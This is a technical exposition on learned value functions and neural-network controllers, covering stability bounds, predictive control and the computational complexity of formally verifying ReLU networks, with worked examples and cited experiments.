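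Shorter time steps weaken the guarantee. If costs are discounted continuously at a rate of 1 per second, γ is about 0.99 for steps of 0.01 seconds and 0.999 for steps of 0.001 seconds. With the same error of 0.1, the bound rises from about 20 to about 200. Over a very short step, different inputs lead to almost the same next state, so the controller must choose between them using tiny differences in V, which an error of fixed size can hide. In continuous time, the choice of input depends on V only through its slope.

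Determining e is also difficult because V* is usually unknown. Singh and Yee suggest using a 1971 result by Evan Porteus, which needs only the change in V̂ after one exact update. If that update changes no value by more than d, then e is at most d/(1 − γ). The bound on the loss becomes 2γd/(1 − γ)², which is 1,980 for d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

### Approximating the slopes as well as the values

Theoretical work on control often bounds the error in the value function V separately from the error in its gradient. For example, *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025) assumes a bound for each and obtains the policy from the gradient.

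A small value error implies a small slope error if the error does not bend sharply. Suppose the error is at most a in absolute value and its second derivative is at most M in absolute value. Comparing the error at two points a distance t on either side of x shows that its slope at x is at most a/t + Mt/2. The best choice of t gives a bound of √(2aM), provided both points lie inside the domain. Halving this bound with M fixed requires making a four times smaller.

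Smooth activation functions and small weights help to limit M. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) needed accurate derivatives in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* because their controller optimises through the value network. They found that tanh units and a suitable L2 penalty on the weights were enough. Their optimiser did not work with ReLU networks, and without the penalty the network overfitted and the number of optimisation steps grew uncontrollably. Meng and colleagues suggested an L2 penalty to speed up ELM-PI's verification, so it could help with both problems.

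A designer can also train on slopes directly by adding the squared gradient error to the loss. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues generated training data by computing optimal trajectories, which provide the gradient of V* and the best input at every point.

PINN-PI does not need such data, because the equation it solves already contains the slopes. The equation can also help prove stability. Let r(x) be the residual when V̂ is substituted into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Under the policy derived from V̂, V̂ changes at the rate −Q(x) − uᵀRu + r(x). If |r(x)| is at most εQ(x) with ε < 1, this rate is negative everywhere except at the target. The condition that Liu checked with α,β-CROWN has this form, so together with positivity it also proves that V̂ is a Lyapunov function. The wavy function violates this bound at its resting points, because V̂ does not change there and r(x) must therefore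 equal the entire running cost, Q(x) + uᵀRu, which is larger than εQ(x).

### Matching the linear policy at the target

Most smooth systems behave almost like the linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu near the target. For a linear system with quadratic costs, standard software can compute the best policy, known as the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). This policy is u = Kx, where the matrix K is called the gain.

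Meng and colleagues use this fact to improve PINN-PI, which they say can produce unstable controllers when implemented naively. In each round, they take the gain Kᵢ of the current policy at the target and solve the Lyapunov equation

P(A + BKᵢ) + (A + BKᵢ)ᵀP = −Q₀ − KᵢᵀRKᵢ

for the matrix P, where xᵀQ₀x approximates the state cost near the target. The next gain should be −R⁻¹BᵀP. They add a term to the loss that measures how far the derivative of the neural policy at the target is from this gain.

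In the scalar example, A = 0 and B = Q₀ = R = 1. If the current gain is −1, the equation gives P = 1 and the next gain is again −1. The policy derived from V̂ has a slope of +1 at the target, so the extra loss term is 2, which is large for an error that hardly affects the average over the box.

With this loss term, PINN-PI stabilised a cart-pole and two quadrotor models in simulation, converging in less than two seconds. Three reinforcement learning algorithms failed to stabilise the same systems. Meng and colleagues attribute much of PINN-PI's success to the term, but PINN-PI differs from the three algorithms in many other ways.

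A penalty does not guarantee the correct gain, whereas a suitable architecture can. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues approximate the gradient of V as

2Px + N(x) − N(0),

where 2Px is the gradient of the LQR value function and N is a neural network. Subtracting N(0) ensures that the gradient is zero at the target, so the closed loop can rest there. The linear part helps with stability near the target, but N can still change the gain slightly. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) removes this weakness with architectures whose gain at the target is exactly that of the LQR, even after poor training.

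Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues tested their approach on a fluid-like system with 64 state variables and two inputs. All the networks had five hidden layers of 32 units, and the training sets contained between 8 and 128 trajectories. For each architecture and training set size, they trained ten networks and simulated each one from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region. Some standard networks with very accurate outputs failed to stabilise the system. One of them followed the optimal trajectory closely for about 15 time units before it diverged. Networks that learned the policy directly failed just as often as those that learned V. Every network with the new architecture, which adds a linear term, stabilised the system in all the simulations, even when the network's accuracy was poor. Network size was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the linear term, which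 needs no extra hidden units.

Neither method controls errors far from the target. An exact gain there proves stability only in some neighbourhood, which may be very small.

### Using the value function only as a terminal cost

A controller can rely less on V̂ by using model predictive control, which plans ahead with the system's equations. At each step, it chooses a sequence of inputs that minimises the cost over a horizon T plus a terminal cost, which is V̂ at the final state. It applies the first input and then plans again.

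Lookahead greatly reduces the damage in the scalar example. The state rests at x if the best plan starts with almost no input. For small x, such a plan follows x cosh t and ends at y = x cosh T. Its last input must agree with the policy derived from V̂ at y, which gives approximately

(1 + tanh T)y = 0.1 sin 20y.

The resting point is about 0.094 with no lookahead, about 0.028 with a one-second horizon and 0.004 with a two-second horizon. The target still repels the state, but the cost per second at rest falls by a factor of several hundred over that range.

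The discounted bound improves much more slowly. Planning T steps ahead amounts to acting greedily on a function whose error is at most γᵀ⁻¹e, so the bound on the loss is 2γᵀe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, planning ten steps ahead instead of one reduces the bound only from 19.8 to 18.1.

For the undiscounted case, *A Physics-Informed Learning Framework to Solve the Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control Problem* (2025) proves a stronger result under its assumptions. As the horizon grows, the value function and policy converge uniformly to the optimal ones for any nonnegative terminal cost. The convergence rate depends on how fast the optimal trajectories approach the target. The wavy function does not meet the nonnegativity requirement because it is negative near the target. Jordana and colleagues rule out negative values by defining V̂ as half the squared Euclidean norm of a network's output.

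They also work without a discount factor, since the classical stability guarantees for predictive control apply to undiscounted costs. On a pendulum with limited torque, their controller's total cost with the same value network was 4.57 with a horizon of one step, 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with twenty.

Jordana and colleagues then simulated a robot arm with 12 state variables, using 1,000 random starting states for each controller. Longer horizons reduced the cost even when the network had learned from nearly exact values. They conclude that the network was not expressive enough, but they did not vary its size, so imperfect training could also be responsible.

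In a test on a real robot arm, the controller with the value function moved the arm over a rod to reach its target, while the controller without it got stuck trying to go underneath. When the rod's orientation was outside the training data, the arm sometimes got stuck but still avoided collisions.

Lookahead makes formal verification harder because the policy is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple formula. The decrease condition from the previous section, in which V is the only learned function, no longer describes the closed loop.

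### Experiments with larger and smaller critics

Most recent experiments on the size of value networks come from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the learned value function a critic. The critic usually estimates the total future reward for a state and an action (the control input). Many algorithms improve the policy by following the critic's derivative with respect to the action, so they also depend on its slope.

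In *FERPO*, Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026) compare REPPO, an algorithm of this type, with their own method, also called FERPO. Their method samples several actions, scores them with the critic and trains the policy to favour the better ones, so it never differentiates the critic. They varied the critic's width on a simulated humanoid walking task while keeping the policy network the same. When the width fell from 124 to 62 units, the average return fell from 23.0 to 6.3 with FERPO and from 22.1 to 4.2 with REPPO. In separate runs with 1,024 units, FERPO achieved 34.0.

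Inaccurate slopes cannot be the whole explanation, because FERPO does not use them and its return also collapsed. A critic that is too small probably gets the values wrong as well. The evidence is limited, since Sanokowski and colleagues did only two runs per algorithm at these widths and did not measure the slope errors. In their main benchmarks, where both methods used the same architectures, FERPO scored 898 and REPPO 891 on a suite of 22 control tasks, while REPPO was slightly better on four humanoid tasks.

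Small critics can also make training less reliable. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) compares critics that have two hidden layers of 64 units with critics that have two hidden layers of 256 units, using ten runs for each setting. The larger critics gave more consistent results at every learning rate and for every type of policy tested.

Errors in a small critic can also spread through its training targets, which in many algorithms depend on the critic's own predictions for the next state. To separate the effect of a critic's size from the effect of its targets, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) trains a second critic on targets from the main one. When the main critic was small, the second had a higher error on new data, whatever its own size. When the main critic had 2,048 units per layer, a second critic with 512 or 1,024 could fit the targets quite well. This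 suggests that a designer could train a large value network first and then fit a smaller one to it for verification, although the experiment did not test stability.

Larger critics do not always help. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that neither a better architecture nor a better training method is enough on its own to make large critics work well. The most consistent improvements came from dynamic sparse training, which keeps only a fixed share of the connections and changes which ones are kept during training. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an overly complex critic can contain sharp artefacts, similar to the ripple in V̂. Penalising complexity improved one algorithm's results on a simulated running task, but results across tasks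 were mixed.

Returns are also a poor measure of stability. Meng and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning policies for the cart-pole often keep the pole swinging around the upright position, which counts as success if the pole stays within a certain range. A controller that settled 0.094 away from its target could score well on that test.

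## Why one wide ReLU layer can be cheap to verify

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, so N units have 2ᴺ on-off combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 units. If all the units are in one hidden layer and the state has only a few dimensions, almost none of these combinations can occur. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) use this fact in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* to prove that verification time grows only polynomially with N for a fixed input dimension and property.

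The theorem covers properties defined by a bounded set P of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, both described by linear inequalities. The verifier must decide whether every input in P gives a permitted output.

### From units to linear programs

The proof is an algorithm with four steps.

1. **Find the hyperplanes.** A unit that computes relu(wᵀx + b) switches on or off where wᵀx + b = 0. This equation describes a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane in general. N units therefore give N hyperplanes, and the verifier can read them directly from the weights.
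2. **List the regions.** N hyperplanes divide the input space into at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N.
3. **Find the affine function on each region.** No hyperplane crosses a region, so each unit is either on throughout the region or off throughout it. Removing the units that are off leaves an affine function.
4. **Solve linear programs.** A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve it in polynomial time. For each region and each inequality on the output, the verifier finds the input in P that comes closest to violating the inequality or violates it most. If no input violates any of them, the property is true. Otherwise, the verifier has a counterexample.

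The bound in step 2 is easy to check in two dimensions. The Nth line crosses each of the N − 1 existing lines at most once, so they divide it into at most N pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, so the new line adds at most N regions. N lines therefore create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + N) regions, or 2,081 for 64 units. In higher dimensions, the existing hyperplanes divide the new one in the same way, and the bound for one dimension fewer limits the number of pieces.

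The verifier also has to find the regions without trying all 2ᴺ combinations. Ferlez and Shoukry use an algorithm that David Avis and Komei Fukuda published in 1996. A simpler method is to add the hyperplanes one at a time and use linear programs to test which regions each new hyperplane cuts. For 64 units in two dimensions, this takes at most 43,744 tests.

Ferlez and Shoukry's bound on the total time is proportional to Nⁿ⁺²/n! times the time for one linear program, where N is the width of the layer and n is the input dimension. The time for one linear program grows polynomially with N. Because the input dimension is in the exponent, it affects the bound far more than the width does. The table gives the largest possible number of regions.

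| Units | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 529 | 41,449 | 15 million |
| 64 | 2,081 | 679,121 | 5.1 billion |
| 128 | 8,257 | 11 million | 1.5 trillion |

Doubling the width multiplies the number of regions by about 4 with two inputs and by about 300 with eight. At 10,000 linear programs per second, checking one inequality for a 64-unit network would take up to 0.2 seconds with two inputs and up to six days with eight.

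### Proving that a linear system never leaves a set

The same algorithm can verify a closed loop if the system is linear and moves in discrete steps, with next state Ax + Bu. The policy is affine on each region, so the next state is also an affine function of x there. For each inequality that defines P, a linear program checks whether any state in the region has a next state that violates it. If there are no violations in any region, a system that starts in P never leaves it. Unlike step-by-step reachability, this one check covers all future time.

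For example, take the earlier system dx/dt = x + u with steps of 0.1 seconds, where the next state is approximately 1.1x + 0.1u. Suppose that the motor can only supply inputs between −1 and 1. The policy

π(x) = 1 − 2relu(x + 0.5) + 2relu(x − 0.5)

equals −2x, cut off at these limits. Its two units switch at −0.5 and 0.5, which gives three regions.

| Region | Control input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
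| x < −0.5 | 1 | 1.1x + 0.1 |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | −2x | 0.9x |
| x > 0.5 | −1 | 1.1x − 0.1 |

If P is the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, the largest possible next state is 1.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.89. By symmetry the smallest is −0.89, so the system never leaves P. For the interval from −1.2 to 1.2, the check fails because the state 1.2 moves to 1.22.

The interval from −1 to 1 passes the check, but a system that starts at 1 stays there. The check therefore proves safety but not stability. It also requires linear dynamics, because a linear program is not enough for nonlinear ones.

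### How depth changes the number of regions

In a network with several hidden layers, only the units in the first layer have straight borders across the whole input space. The input to a second-layer unit is a different affine function on each region of the first layer, so the unit's border can bend where it crosses between regions.

However, the border is still straight within each region. A layer of w units can therefore divide each region into at most C(w,0) + … + C(w,n) parts, and multiplying this bound across the layers bounds the total number of regions. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) use this argument to verify a network with h hidden layers of width w in time proportional to w^(hn), up to a polynomial factor. With depth and input dimension fixed, verifying a deeper network therefore also takes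 time polynomial in the width, but the exponent is h times as large as for one layer.

Some deep networks do have a huge number of regions. Ferlez and Shoukry cite a 2014 paper by Guido Montúfar and colleagues, who constructed networks in which the number grows exponentially with depth. Each layer folds the input space. For example, four ReLU units can turn an input between 0 and 1 into a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back twice, so each quarter of the interval covers the full range from 0 to 1. A layer of eight units can do this for two inputs at once, which maps each of 16 small squares onto the whole square. Seven such layers produce 16⁷ small squares, or about 268 million. An eighth layer of eight units can divide each of these into up to 37 regions, for a total of up to 9,932,111,872.

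The next table compares four ways to arrange 64 units with two inputs. The middle column gives the number of regions this construction achieves, and the last column gives the upper limit found by multiplying the limits for each layer.

| Hidden layers × width | Regions achieved | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 2,081 | 2,081 |
| 2 × 32 | 135,424 | 279,841 |
| 4 × 16 | 36 million | 352 million |
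| 8 × 8 | 9.9 billion | 3.5 trillion |

These numbers are for specially chosen weights, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. Verifiers that do not list the regions may also behave differently, as early experiments by Kuper and colleagues suggest.

The comparison is also between networks with the same number of units, which may represent different functions. A network with one hidden layer would need about 141,000 units to have 9.9 billion regions, and checking them one by one would take as many linear programs as for the deep network. Ferlez and Shoukry stress that their theorem concerns the size of a network and not its expressivity. One wide layer limits how complicated the policy can be, but it does not make a complicated policy easy to verify. This limit is an advantage if the machine needs only a simple policy, although some policies have a structure that a deeper network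 can represent with fewer units.

### Two-level lattice networks

Verification can also take polynomial time for a network with more than one hidden layer if its borders are easy to find. Ferlez and Shoukry prove this for two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes N affine functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, and outputs the largest of the M minimums. ReLU layers can compute both the minimums and the maximum. Any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces can be written in this form.

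The cut-off policy from the example above is

π(x) = max(−1, min(1, −2x)).

It uses the three affine functions 1, −1 and −2x. The first group contains 1 and −2x, and the second contains only −1.

The output of a lattice network can change from one affine function to another only where the two are equal, so the possible borders are the hyperplanes where pairs of functions are equal. N functions have at most N(N − 1)/2 such hyperplanes. Within each region between them, the order of the functions from smallest to largest is fixed, so the verifier can determine every minimum and the maximum from that order. In the example, −2x equals 1 at x = −0.5 and −1 at x = 0.5, and the two constants are never equal, which gives the same two borders as before.

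The remaining steps are the same as for a single hidden layer, but they involve more hyperplanes. Two inputs and 64 affine functions can produce 2,016 lines and about two million regions. For a network with one output, the running-time bound is proportional to M × N²ⁿ⁺³/n! multiplied by the time to solve one linear program. This is still polynomial for a fixed n, but the exponent is about twice as large as for a single hidden layer.

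Ferlez and Shoukry tested a program for lattice networks with two inputs and between 8 and 64 affine functions, using 20 random networks of each size. The time to list the regions grew almost in proportion to their number. They also used the program to check whether random linear systems could leave a given set. Every system could, so the program almost always found a counterexample early, and the running times are a poor guide to how long a complete proof would take.

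A lattice network can also be an inefficient way to represent a policy, because it must store every distinct affine function that appears in the output. Representing one of Montúfar's deep networks could therefore take an exponentially larger lattice network. But a lattice network stores each affine function only once, even if the policy uses it in many separate regions.

### Why the cost grows with the input dimension

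The polynomial bounds hold only for a fixed input dimension. If the dimension can grow with the network, verification is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The original proof, in the 2017 paper on Reluplex, converts 3-SAT problems into verification problems. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The network in the proof has one input per variable, so a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables becomes a 100-dimensional verification problem.

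Froese and colleagues showed in an earlier paper that verification is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a property as simple as whether the output is ever positive.

Froese and colleagues prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension n. This makes it unlikely that there is a faster algorithm than listing the regions that runs in time f(n) × Nᶜ, where f can be any function of n but the exponent c is the same for every dimension. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. If verification were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in a large class called W[1] would be too. Most complexity theorists consider this impossible, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1].

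The proof turns a graph problem into a network. Every node of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that an edge joins every chosen pair. Such a choice is called a clique. The network has k inputs, one for each colour, and its output is a sum of narrow peaks:

- Each node has its own whole number. The output rises by 1 where the input for the node's colour equals this number.
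- For each edge, the output rises by 1 where the inputs for its two colours add up to the sum of its two node numbers.

No two pairs of numbers can have the same sum. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, only 2 and 4 add up to 6. Three ReLU units produce each peak, so one hidden layer is enough. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph has a clique and never exceeds 5 otherwise. A verifier that proves the output never exceeds 5 therefore also proves that the graph has no clique.

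Verification gets harder in this classification as layers are added. With h hidden layers, it is W[h]-hard with respect to the input dimension, and each class in the hierarchy W[1], W[2], and so on contains the one before it.

### Deep networks with only one input

A network with one input and one hidden layer of N units is easy to verify because the units divide the input line into at most N + 1 intervals. Froese and colleagues prove that verification becomes NP-hard, even with one input, if the network can have any number of layers.

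*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even for a network of width 4, it is NP-complete to decide whether the output is ever zero for inputs between 0 and 1. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard and have solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time.) For width 1, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the network's output can only rise or only fall and has at most 2L + 2 affine pieces, where L is the number of hidden layers. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 is still unknown.

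Their proof also starts from 3-SAT, but it stores the values of all the variables in a single input number. Each variable is one base-4 digit, 1 for true and 3 for false. If the first variable is true and the second is false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network extracts the digits and checks the conditions one at a time, so its depth grows with the number of variables multiplied by the number of conditions.

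The digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between the valid inputs, and the network's output can change gradually within those gaps. Ordinary binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps at 1/2, and a ReLU network's output is continuous.

However, the verifier must consider every number between 0 and 1, including those that do not represent valid choices. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a block of width 2 that folds the interval once for each variable. Its final output is zero only at the valid inputs and at inputs very close to a few other numbers, which later layers handle correctly. One more unit carries this output to the end of the network, bringing the width to 4.

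These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proof are unlike trained controllers. For example, with ten variables and ten conditions, the transition zones in the folding block are about 10⁻²⁰⁰ wide. Unless P = NP, the result still rules out a general polynomial-time algorithm for narrow networks, so limiting the width alone cannot make verification tractable.

### Which results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

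The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in subexponential time (2^o(v)). An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) also cites a refutation by Anthropic's Claude.

Froese and colleagues had used ETH to show that listing the regions is close to the best possible method. They concluded that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the input dimension for networks with one hidden layer, and to the number of layers for networks with one input. Neither bound is proven any longer, although they may still be true.

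The other results do not assume ETH. Ferlez and Shoukry's theorems and the bounds on the number of regions require no unproven assumption. The NP-hardness results, including the one for width 4, rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP. The W[1]-hardness result depends on FPT ≠ W[1], which follows from ETH but could be true even if ETH is false.

W[1]-hardness gives a weaker limit than the lost bounds. It implies that the exponent cannot stay constant as the dimension grows, but it doesn't determine how fast the exponent must grow. Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, says that FPT ≠ W[1] seems too weak to distinguish an exponent proportional to k from one proportional to √k. With eight inputs, these could be N⁸ and roughly N³.

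Researchers are already trying to replace the lost bounds. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) surveys earlier bounds that FPT ≠ W[1] can support and proves seven more for graph problems and set systems. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) instead starts from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 and which remains plausible.

The refutation does not give engineers a faster verifier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

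## Replacing a predictive controller with a ReLU network: the case for depth

One wide hidden layer suits a verifier that lists linear regions. A verifier that uses mixed-integer programming needs a binary variable for each ReLU unit, which may favour a deeper network with fewer units. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) make this argument for networks that imitate model predictive controllers in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*.

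### Why engineers replace the controller

A predictive controller replans its inputs at every step, and its main advantage is that it can keep the state and the input within limits. For a linear system with next state x⁺ = Ax + Bu, it usually chooses the N-step plan that minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over the steps plus a terminal cost xᵀPx, subject to linear inequalities. This is a quadratic program, which computers solve reliably but not always quickly enough. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports that exact predictive control consistently missed the tool's 1-millisecond control cycle, while a network trained to imitate it could run in real time.

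Another way to save time is to compute the whole policy in advance. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the policy is continuous and affine on each of finitely many regions, so a microcontroller can store the regions and look up the current one. But the number of regions can grow exponentially. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) reports that two masses connected by springs, with a horizon of only seven steps, required 2,317 regions and 692 kilobytes of storage. A network with six hidden layers of 6 units took less than 2 kilobytes. The network only approximates the policy, however, so the predictive controller's stability guarantee no longer applies automatically.

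### Writing both policies as one mixed-integer program

Schwan and colleagues encode both the network and the predictive controller so that an optimiser can search for the state where the two policies differ most.

Suppose that the input y of a ReLU unit always lies between l < 0 and h > 0. The unit's output z = max(0, y) is the only solution of these constraints, where β is either 0 or 1:

- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y
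- z ≤ hβ
- z ≤ y − l(1 − β)

If β = 1, the constraints force z = y. If β = 0, they force z = 0. The encoding is therefore exact.

The solver first lets β take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem without yes-or-no variables. Eliminating β gives z ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l), the same upper line as in bound propagation. The solver uses this relaxed problem to discard many on-off patterns at once, and can discard more if l and h are close to the true limits. A unit that is always on or always off needs no β.

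The predictive controller has no formula to encode, but its optimality conditions identify the best plan. For example, take the system x⁺ = x + u with inputs between −1 and 1. The controller plans one step ahead, with a cost of x²/2 + u² for the step and a terminal cost equal to the square of the next state. It therefore minimises u² + (x + u)², and the best input is −x/2, cut off at −1 and 1. The optimality conditions are

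4u + 2x + λ₁ − λ₂ = 0, λ₁(1 − u) = 0, λ₂(1 + u) = 0,

where the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are at least zero. Each multiplier can be positive only if the input is at the corresponding limit.

The products are not linear, so Schwan and colleagues replace each one with a variable that is either 0 or 1. For the upper limit, the constraints are λ₁ ≤ Mβ₁ and 1 − u ≤ M(1 − β₁), where M is large enough not to exclude any solution. At x = −3, the solution has β₁ = 1, which forces u = 1, and the first equation gives λ₁ = 2.

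Every inequality in the planning problem adds one such variable, so a longer horizon makes the program larger even if the network stays the same.

### Two ways to prove stability

The first method computes the worst-case error, which is the largest difference, over a set of states, between the control input the network produces and the one the predictive controller produces. If a network's outputs in the scalar example were all 10% too small, the worst-case error would be 0.1 and would occur wherever |x| is at least 2.

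This number is useful if the predictive controller is robust. A tube controller, for example, plans a path under slightly stricter limits and adds linear feedback that keeps the real state in a small set around the path despite disturbances up to a chosen size. The network's error acts on the system like a disturbance to the input. If the worst-case error is within the tolerated size, the system respects its limits and converges to a small set around the target. Schwan and colleagues switch to a linear policy inside that set to make the system converge to the target itself.

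The second method does not need a robust controller. It uses the cost of the best plan, J\*(x), as a Lyapunov function and checks that

J\*(x) − J\*(x⁺) ≥ ε‖x‖²

for some ε > 0, where x⁺ is the next state under the network. In the scalar example, J\*(x) = x² if |x| is at most 2. With outputs 10% too small, the next state is 0.55x, so J\* falls by about 70% per step. From x = 3, the system moves to 2.1 and J\* falls from 9.5 to about 4.4. The network passes because its error only slows the system down.

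For a longer horizon, J\*(x⁺) is itself the result of an optimisation. Schwan and colleagues therefore include the optimality conditions of the plan that starts at x⁺. The resulting program has a nonconvex quadratic objective, which usually makes it harder to solve than the program for the worst-case error.

They also propose a simpler sufficient condition. The verifier takes the best plan that begins with the network's input and checks that its cost exceeds that of the best plan overall by at most the cost of one step minus ε‖x‖². One step later, the controller could follow the rest of this plan and add one more step under the linear policy. By the usual assumption on the terminal cost, the new plan's cost is lower than the old one's by at least the cost of the step just taken, so J\* must fall.

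Both versions require the network's input to be exactly zero at the target. As with other Lyapunov functions, the proof covers a sublevel set of J\* that lies inside the tested set of states.

### The power converter

Schwan and colleagues applied these methods to a converter that regulates a direct-current voltage. Its state is a current and a voltage, and its control input is the fraction of time that a switch is on.

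The robust study used a tube controller with a horizon of 20 steps that tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 5,000 samples of the controller's policy, had a worst-case error of 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the network keeps the linear model within its limits and brings it to a small set around the target from every state where the tube controller has a feasible plan. This leaves a tolerance of only 0.027 for physical disturbances.

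Another network imitated an ordinary predictive controller with a horizon of 10 steps. One of its layers solves a small quadratic program, which the same encoding can describe. Both versions of the direct test proved stability, even though the network's worst-case error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the input's full range. They could guarantee convergence only from a very small set of starting states, because the calculation relied on a crude bound on the network's slope.

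The second network also ran on a real converter. An inexpensive microcontroller computed each input in at most 27.5 microseconds, well within the 100-microsecond cycle, and the converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds.

### Which networks passed on a double integrator

The double integrator is a mass that moves along a line under a limited force, and its state is its position and velocity. Schwan and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers and units, each on 1,000 samples, to imitate a predictive controller for this system. They then compared their direct test with an earlier one from Fabiani and Goulart's *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021).

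The direct test proved that the closed loop converges to the target even for some networks with very few layers and units. The failed networks that the paper discusses had one hidden layer of 8 to 12 units. Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to randomness in training, since the result depends on the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate. They expect more careful training to produce networks of this size that pass. This is plausible because smaller networks passed, but they do not report retraining the ones that failed.

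Under Fabiani and Goulart's test, the system is guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of the target if the worst-case error is small enough. It then converges to the target if the error also has a small enough Lipschitz constant, which here is the largest difference between the slopes of the two policies.

For the double integrator, an error below 0.1673 guaranteed convergence to some neighbourhood, and sufficiently large networks achieved this. Making the neighbourhood small enough for the second part required an error below 0.0010, but none of the networks reached that. The Lipschitz constant had to be below 0.0436, but it was generally orders of magnitude larger. The test therefore could not prove convergence to the target for a network of any size in the sweep.

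The slope condition is hard for a trained ReLU network to meet. Near the target, the predictive controller is linear, so the network must have nearly the same slope in every linear region there. A single tiny region with the wrong slope fails the test, even if it hardly changes the control input. Extra units may not help, because they can create more such regions. Schwan and colleagues say the Lipschitz constant can grow significantly if the network has too many parameters.

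In Fabiani and Goulart's experiments with two to four connected masses, four of six networks met both of the test's conditions. The two that failed performed only about 0.001% worse than the predictive controller in simulation, so failing the test is weak evidence of a bad controller.

Computing the worst-case error in these experiments took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop. The longest computation was for a network with three hidden layers of 20 units. A network with two layers of 30 took half as long, for a system with the same number of state variables but one fewer control input. Fabiani and Goulart found that the number of inputs strongly affects the running time, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

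### How solve time grew, and what the sweep left out

Schwan and colleagues also measured how long the optimiser took to compute the worst-case error for networks of different sizes. They used the converter's ordinary predictive controller with a horizon of 10 steps and ran the solver with 32 threads. The time grew exponentially with both the number of hidden layers and the number of units per layer. They attribute this growth to the yes-or-no variable that each unit adds.

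They conclude that deeper networks are preferable. A network's ability to represent complicated functions grows faster with depth than with width, so a deep network should need fewer units, and therefore fewer binary variables, to represent the same policy.

The sweep did not test this, because each additional layer also added units and Schwan and colleagues did not train the networks to the same accuracy. They say they were mainly interested in how the solver performed. A fair comparison would require training deep and shallow networks to the same worst-case error and then timing the verifier on each.

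The predictive controller can also account for a large part of the program. The converter's tube controller limits two state variables and one input, which gives six inequalities per step. Over 20 steps, these add 120 binary variables, not counting the terminal set, while the network's two layers of 50 units add at most 100. In a separate test with four hidden layers, longer horizons also increased the solve time.

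Computing the worst-case error was faster than running the direct tests on small problems but slower on large ones, which was unexpected because its program looks easier.

### A function that strongly favours depth

The best case for depth is a function that repeats the same operation many times. On inputs from 0 to 1, the tent map

t(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. (*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a third unit so that the function is also zero outside this interval.) Each half of the interval covers the full range from 0 to 1, so applying the map again doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 ReLU units and produce 1,024 pieces.

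In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit can add only one kink, so a shallow version of the function needs at least 1,023 units to produce its 1,023 kinks. Matus Telgarsky used compositions of this kind in the approximation proof that Mukherjee and Talukdar recount.

| | Ten hidden layers of 2 | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 20 | at least 1,023 |
| Yes-or-no variables | 10 to 19 | at least 1,023 |
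| Linear pieces | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The mixed-integer program for the deep network is far smaller, but its size depends on the bounds. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the first tent's output between −2 and 2. This bound widens with every layer, reaching −2,046 to 1,024 after ten layers, although the true range is always 0 to 1. With these bounds, 19 of the 20 units appear to switch on and off.

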